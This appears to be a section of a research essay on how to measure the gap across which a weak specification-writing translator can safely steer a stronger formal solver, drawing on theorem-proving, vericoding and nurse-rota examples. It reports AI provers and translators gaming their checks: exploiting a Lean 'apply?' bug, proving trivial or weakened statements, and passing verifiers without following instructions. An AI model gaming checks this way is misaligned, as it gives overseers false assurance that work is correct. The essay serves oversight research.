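Trivially easy specifications are most dangerous when the solver rarely succeeds on faithful ones. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems, or about 2.5%. Suppose, using invented figures, that a solver with this success rate on faithful statements received a set in which 10% were unfaithful, and that it could prove 40% of the unfaithful ones. Then 64% of its proofs would be of the wrong statement. This fits the experience of the maintainers of *Formal Conjectures*, who regularly run AlphaProof and similar provers on their statements and mainly find mistranslations.

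In late 2025, for example, a system called Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, proved the well-known Erdős problem 124. Nguyễn (2025) asked on a forum for Lean users whether this was a big deal (*Erdos 124 AI Solution*), and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody first had to confirm that the formal statement was correct. Accounts of the error differ. Ammanamanchi and colleagues attribute it to the formal statement, which they call weaker than Erdős intended. But the mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, says that Erdős himself left out a key condition, which made the problem follow from a known result. If Tao is right, the translator could have followed Erdős's wording exactly and still missed what he wanted.

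Mathematicians looked closely at problem 124 because an easy proof of an old open problem is surprising. But a ward manager expects the computer to produce a rota quickly, so a fast answer gives her no reason to suspect that the specification was over-simplified.

### A solver that does not model its judge

Somebody still has to read the solver's answer. The experiments on debate and other oversight games may overstate the danger of doing so, because the stronger side in those games tried to defeat the overseer. A human-blind solver trained with a proof checker has no human judge to please and no model of one. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument implies that if its answers look good, that is better evidence that they are good than it would be for a solver that tries to persuade. The low success rates that Engels and colleagues projected for oversight across a 400-point gap probably don't apply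 to such a solver, at least to the extent that those rates depend on persuasion.

A search can exploit a loophole without knowing anything about the people who left it open. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in older versions of Lean that let a command called "apply?" report success when the kernel had not checked a complete proof. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. That prover is a language model, but exploiting the bug required no knowledge of people. A training process that rewards every attempt the checker appears to accept will also reward attempts that use a bug like this one. The Lean developers have since fixed the bug, and a separate tool now applies stricter checks to proofs.

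A loophole in a specification is harder to fix, because no program can check the specification against the person's wishes. The sorting routine that always returned an empty list exploited this kind of loophole. A solver can do this just by searching well enough to find an answer the translator did not think to exclude, even if it has no concept of harm, and a stronger solver will find more such answers. The oversight results therefore probably overstate the risk that this kind of solver would manipulate people, and they give little idea of how often it would exploit a bad specification.

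Stronger systems' mistakes may also be harder to notice even when nobody is trying to hide them. *Variation in Verification* (2025) had language models judge other models' answers to set problems. Both a weak judge and a strong one rejected fewer of the wrong answers when stronger models had written them. The answers were in ordinary language, so part of the effect may come from fluent writing, which a table of zeros and ones doesn't have.

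The fluent writing comes later, when the translator explains the answer to the person. In a similar arrangement, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) keeps a solver fixed and trains a separate translator to rewrite its solutions so that a verifier can check them. The paper counts a rewrite as faithful if it reaches the same final answer as the solver. That test is sensible for a mathematics problem with a single answer, but it would not be enough for a long plan, because two descriptions can give the same total cost and differ on almost everything else.

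*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) points out that even for a theorem, a valid Lean proof doesn't show that the accompanying explanation is right, because the written argument for a true theorem can still contain false steps. The paper also argues that faithfully translating a whole mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given computer program will ever stop, which no program can do for every case. That result concerns all possible texts, so it doesn't rule out a reliable summary of a nurses' rota. A small program could compare every number in the summary with the table, but it wouldn't detect an omission, such as the translator leaving out the one nurse who never gets a free weekend.

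## How could the workable gap be measured for a given translator and solver?

A laboratory could measure the workable gap by giving the same requests to several translators and running each resulting specification through several solvers. Nobody seems to have run the whole experiment, but published work on theorem proving and program verification covers parts of it.

### Setting up the grid

Suppose a laboratory chooses four translators and five solvers, and collects 300 scheduling requests from hospital wards. The experiment could run like this:

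1. Experts interview each ward manager and write a faithful specification, which a second expert checks.
2. Each translator writes its own specification from the manager's original request, without seeing the experts' version.
3. Each solver attempts every specification, including the experts'. That makes 5 × 5 × 300 = 7,500 attempts.
4. A proof checker rejects any answer that doesn't satisfy its specification.
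5. Experts who don't know which pair produced an answer sort the remaining ones into useful correct answers and answers to the wrong question.

The laboratory should also count the requests that end without an answer, because returning no rota does less harm than returning a bad one.

Step 1 needs a second expert because people make mistakes in formal statements too. Min and colleagues cite corrections to 118 of the 371 human-written statements in ProofNet, a benchmark of university mathematics. A similar error in the experts' column would distort every comparison with that column.

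Using a language model instead of the experts in step 5 would be cheaper but riskier. Ospanov and colleagues tested a model that overrated the translators Herald and Kimina when they could make up to 128 attempts at each problem. They suspect that many attempts give the model more chances to approve a wrong translation. When Kimina had only one attempt, the model underrated it, approving 59% of the test translations when human experts approved 88%.

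Partial scores can also be misleading, because easy specifications can inflate them. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark on which AI agents build whole verified software projects, therefore counts a project only if the agent proves every specification in it. A rota that satisfies 19 of 20 conditions should likewise count as a failure.

The laboratory has to rank the translators by how many faithful specifications they write, and the solvers by how many of the experts' specifications they solve, because general reputation is a poor substitute. *ITPEval* (2026) tested models on translating statements from one proof language into another, which is easier to score than translating from English. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 29.1% of the pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on fewer than 10%. Unfamiliar code libraries seemed to cause more of the failures than difficult mathematics did.

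At least one solver should be conventional software such as Z3, which has no training data. The others will probably be language models that know a lot about people, so without such software the experiment would provide no evidence about human-blind solvers.

### An adapted recovery measure

PGR compares a student with its supervisor and its ceiling. For a translator and solver, the laboratory can keep the solver fixed and compare specifications from the weak translator alone, the same translator with help, and the experts.

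share recovered = (assisted − weak alone) / (expert − weak alone)

If the weak translator's specifications lead to useful correct answers for 40% of requests, the experts' for 80% and the assisted translator's for 64%, the share recovered is (64 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.6. Repeating this with each solver produces a curve. The invented figures below show three ways the curve could continue when the laboratory switches to a stronger solver.

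| Solver | Weak alone | Assisted | Expert | Share recovered | Points lost compared with expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 64% | 80% | 0.6 | 16 |
| Stronger, falling curve | 45% | 65% | 95% | 0.4 | 30 |
| Stronger, flat curve | 45% | 75% | 95% | 0.6 | 20 |
| Stronger, rising curve | 45% | 85% | 95% | 0.8 | 10 |

A falling curve means that the experts' specifications benefit much more from the stronger solver than the assisted translator's do, so the laboratory would gain more by improving the translator. A flat curve means the help keeps its relative value, although the translator can still lose more answers than before, as it does here. A rising curve would suggest that a stronger solver makes the help more effective, which could happen if the help consists of using the solver to check for contradictions.

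These curves don't show how often the solver answers the wrong question, so the laboratory has to plot that separately. It should also decide before the experiment how high a rate of such answers it will accept. The workable gap for a translator is then the widest gap at which the translator and solver stay below that rate and a stronger solver still adds useful answers.

The experiment needs requests that have many valid answers, such as staff rotas, because theorems alone would make the test too easy. A proof of a faithfully translated statement is always useful, so a solver that can prove everything a weaker one can will never produce fewer useful proofs. It might produce fewer useful rotas, because a stronger solver can find a loophole in the specification where a weaker one would return an ordinary-looking rota that the manager likes.

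### What vericoding results add

In vericoding, a person writes a specification, and a language model writes both a program and a proof that the program meets it. This corresponds to the experts' column of the grid. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) reported success rates of 27% in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Tegmark, a co-author, also gave these figures in *Provably Safe AI* (2025). A task counted as solved if any of nine models solved it, so single models had lower success rates.

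| Language | Any of nine models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Rust, with the Verus verifier | 44.3% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 26.8% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

GPT-5 solved 66.1% of the tasks in Dafny, so its score depended heavily on the language. The task sets differ somewhat, but a laboratory should still measure a solver's strength in the language its translators will use.

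Models had translated many of the benchmark's specifications, either from ordinary documentation or from another formal language, although Tegmark described people as writing them. Bursuc and colleagues inspected five successful solutions for each language and source. Roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations, so about a quarter of these verified programs solved a different problem from the intended one.

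In a separate test on one group of tasks, the models also received a description of each task in ordinary language, which did not improve their success rate. This is mildly encouraging for using a solver that sees only the specification, but the test counted only verified programs, so it could not show whether the description brought them closer to what someone wanted.

Newer results vary with the difficulty of the tasks:

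- *AlgoVeri* (2026) used classical algorithms. With up to 15 rounds of repairs, Gemini 3 Flash got 40.3% fully correct in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. Some models passed the verifier without following the instructions.
- *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) repeated 423 of the Lean tasks from Bursuc's benchmark with step-by-step reasoning turned off. GPT-5.4 did best, at 24.6%. The closed American models gained only 0.7 to 4.0 points over their predecessors on the same tasks.
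- *AxDafny* (2026) let models revise their Dafny programs over 15 rounds, which raised success on one benchmark by 25% to 33%. It also converted verified programs to Python and ran them on the original programming tests.

The last of these steps would be useful in the grid, because tests that don't come from the specification can expose a program that satisfies a bad specification.

### Changing the translator while the prover stays the same

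The previous section's evidence on answers to the wrong question came from Ospanov and colleagues' study of two translators and five provers. They also ran the provers on statements that people had written and checked, and those results provide the ceiling that the adapted measure needs. In the table, Herald is the weak translator and Kimina is the improved one. The scores are averaged over the two halves of the benchmark, use the full competition wording and include no credit for oversimplified problems.

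| Prover | Herald | Kimina | Expert statements | Share recovered by Kimina | Points lost compared with expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 34% | 41% | 45% | 0.62 | 4 |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 37% | 46% | 52% | 0.61 | 6 |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 40% | 54% | 62% | 0.64 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 45% | 56% | 67% | 0.50 | 11 |
| Goedel-V2 | 48% | 62% | 73% | 0.56 | 11 |

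As the provers improve, the share recovered stays roughly flat, perhaps falling slightly, but the loss from using Kimina instead of an expert nearly triples. That loss would probably keep growing with better provers. Experts judged that Kimina had stated about 76% of these problems correctly, so a perfect prover could solve only about 76% of them from Kimina's statements, compared with all of them from expert statements, a loss of about 24 points.

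The two halves of the benchmark, with 244 problems each, give different curves. On the test half, the share recovered fell from 1.00 with the weakest prover to 0.60 with the strongest. On the other half, it rose from 0.40 to 0.50. A laboratory that ran only the test half would have reported a clear decline.

In *Mathesis*, Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) produced a second grid by running four provers on statements from four translators and from people. (This is Xuejun Yu, not the Yu whose distillation method came up earlier.) On the miniF2F test problems, their best translator recovered between 0.84 and 1.00 of the difference in solve rate between Herald's statements and the human ones, with no steady trend by prover strength. A trend would have been hard to see because the provers were close in strength, solving between 58% and 69% of the human statements.

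On harder problems from China's university entrance exam, the share recovered was above 1 with every prover. With the team's own prover, the best translator's statements led to proofs for 18.0% of the problems, while the human statements led to proofs for 13.7%. Yu and colleagues suggest that the human statements spelled out every condition very precisely, a style the provers had rarely seen in training. They also suggest that the automatic check on the translations may have let some unfaithful ones through. In a separate test, the check was right about 94% of the statements it passed.

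A share above 1 is therefore a reason to inspect the answers before treating the result as a success. The translator may be writing in a form the solver handles well, which is an advantage, or the solver may be proving easier statements than the ones people asked for.

The same translator raises another concern, because its final stage of training rewarded statements that a prover later proved. The statements first had to pass a check by Lean and a check of their meaning. Without a good check, this reward would favour mistakes that make a statement easier to prove, such as one that Yu and colleagues found in Kimina's work. Asked to state that a certain sequence increases by equal steps, Kimina included the equal steps among the assumptions. A prover could then prove the statement by restating an assumption.

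### Would non-experts approve the right specifications?

The laboratory could add a sandwiching arm to test how well non-experts can judge the translator's specifications. Non-experts would see each specification with the translator's explanation and approve or reject it. Experts would join only at the end, to mark which approved specifications were faithful.

People may not be able to do this by reading the specification. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people, most of them unfamiliar with formal methods, the rules for a robot's movements in a game of capture the flag and asked them whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. A ward manager would face much the same question about whether every rota that satisfies her specification is acceptable.

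Participants chose the right answer out of three 45% of the time. They tended to approve the specifications, so they were fairly accurate on valid ones and usually wrong on ones that allowed the team to lose. They were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Siu and colleagues showed some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees, but found no significant difference in accuracy. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better.

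Because of this tendency to approve, the laboratory should include some specifications it knows are unfaithful and report how often people approve them. Suppose a translator gets 90% of its specifications right, and people approve 90% of the faithful ones and 60% of the unfaithful ones. Of 1,000 specifications, they approve 810 faithful and 60 unfaithful ones, so 6.9% of those approved are unfaithful, compared with 10% before review. If people approved only 10% of the unfaithful ones, the figure would fall to 1.2%. The laboratory could have one group read descriptions and another compare sample rotas, to see which form of help lowers the 60% approval rate for unfaithful specifications.

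### How many requests are enough?

A translator-solver pair that gives no wrong answers in 300 trials may still give them at a rate of almost 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 trials would be 0.99^300, or just under 5%, so the result only just rules out that rate at the usual 5% threshold. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible rate after n trials with no wrong answers is 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 such trials.

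Comparing translator-solver pairs takes even more requests. The laboratory would need roughly 2,300 separate requests for each pair to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 1% error rate and a 2% error rate. Giving every pair the same requests helps, because no pair then gets an easier set than another.

The requests must also be varied. Three hundred versions of one rota problem may all depend on the same interpretation of "senior", so testing them all would add little to testing one. Any limit measured in the experiment applies only to requests like those it used.

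The experts need less time than the size of the grid suggests, because a translator's specification is the same whichever solver receives it. They can judge 1,200 specifications from four translators instead of 6,000 separate attempts. They would need to check individual answers only where the specification was unfaithful, since some of those rotas may be acceptable by luck.

### Widening the gap with intermediate steps and questions

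If a translator is too weak to work with the solver directly, the laboratory could put a stronger translator between them, much as nested oversight crosses a large gap in steps. This helps only if the steps are reliable, because each one can change the meaning. If a single translation is faithful 80% of the time, two steps that are each faithful 95% of the time raise this to about 90%, but two that are each faithful 88% of the time lower it to about 77%.

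No study seems to have tested a chain of translators in this way. The nearest evidence comes from mathematics, where experts sometimes write a "blueprint" that breaks a proof into small statements in a style between ordinary and formal language. An AI system then translates the statements one at a time. Min and colleagues report that such a project formalized a stronger version of the prime number theorem in three weeks, whereas people took a year and a half to formalize the original theorem. However, the later project had a much larger library to build on, and writing a blueprint still takes experts a lot of work.

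There is more direct evidence for clarifying questions. In the website experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the target document met every requirement by definition, so we can set the ceiling at 1 and calculate the adapted measure. Compared with no conversation, the question tree recovered 0.36 of the possible improvement for GPT-5, 0.17 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.05 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude started from the highest score, so the questions may add less when a model is already good at guessing what people want. The experiments used requirements in ordinary language and mostly simulated users, so the figures for formal specifications could be quite different.

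### Using the solver to compare specifications

A solver can also help check the specifications it receives. If two translators independently write specifications for the same request, the solver can look for a rota that satisfies only one of them, and the manager can judge that rota, much as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. If the solver proves that no such rota exists, the two specifications are equivalent.

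In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) used a version of this test that needs only one translator. A language model translated a legal rule into logic, translated the result back into English, and then translated that English into logic again without seeing its earlier work. Z3 checked whether the two formal versions were equivalent. If they weren't, a model tried to find which of the three translations was wrong and repaired only that one, up to three times.

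The researchers tried this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. After repairs, rules that still failed the test showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much change in meaning as those that passed. This evidence is indirect, because another language model estimated the change by comparing each original rule with its back-translation. Repairs worked best when Claude found the faulty step and lost their advantage when GPT-5.2 did, so the method depends on a good diagnosis. They had also given the models a fixed, partly handmade vocabulary for each area of law, which made translation easier.

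A stronger solver improves the comparison for rotas because it is better at finding a case where two specifications differ. For theorems, a solver with unlimited proving power would make the comparison useless, because all true statements would count as equivalent. Min and colleagues point out that even the restricted checker described earlier can count n × 1 = n and n + 0 = n as equivalent, because both are easy to prove.

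### Why two translators may agree on a mistake

Agreement is good evidence only if the translators tend to make different mistakes. Amrollahi and colleagues warn that the formal versions in their test may agree with each other and still not match the original rule. *Divide and Translate* (2024) generated several translations of a sentence, used a solver to group the equivalent ones and chose from the largest group. It found that the language model sometimes repeated a mistake, which produced a group of equivalent wrong formulas.

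Different models can also make the same mistakes, because they learn from much the same text and may pick up the same usual interpretation of a word. Both may also go wrong because the request is ambiguous or omits something neither could know. If both translators think "senior" means a pay band, the solver will correctly report that their specifications are equivalent, even if the user meant something else.

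Suppose two translators are each wrong on 10% of requests. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 81% of requests and both are wrong on 1%. Even if they made the same mistake every time both were wrong, only about 1.2% of the specifications they agreed on would be unfaithful. Now suppose they make the same mistake on 5% of requests, and each makes a mistake alone on another 5%. They then agree on 90% of requests, and about 5.6% of those specifications (5 out of 90) are unfaithful, so comparing the translators removes less than half of the original 10% error rate.

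*FOL-Proof* (2026) tries to avoid shared mistakes by replacing one of the two translators. It derives possible formal meanings from a separate linguistic analysis of the sentence and uses a solver to compare the language model's translation with them. This should help with mistakes peculiar to language models, but it can't supply information missing from the sentence, such as how the manager judges seniority.

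### Looking for absurd consequences

The solver can also reveal faults in a specification by working out what follows from it. The simplest test is whether the specification is trivial. *AIProver* rejects a formal statement if basic automatic proof methods alone can prove it, since a real theorem should usually require more. According to its instructions, a model can still pass this test by stating a different theorem that is real and difficult.

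For a rota, the solver could search for the worst schedule that the specification allows. The translator might have it maximize the number of split weekends, or how often the most recently hired nurse is in charge. The manager would recognize the problem at once, even if every translator had made the same mistake. A stronger solver helps here because it can find bad schedules that a weaker one would miss. But somebody still has to think of checking weekends or new staff, and no study described here has measured how often translators would.
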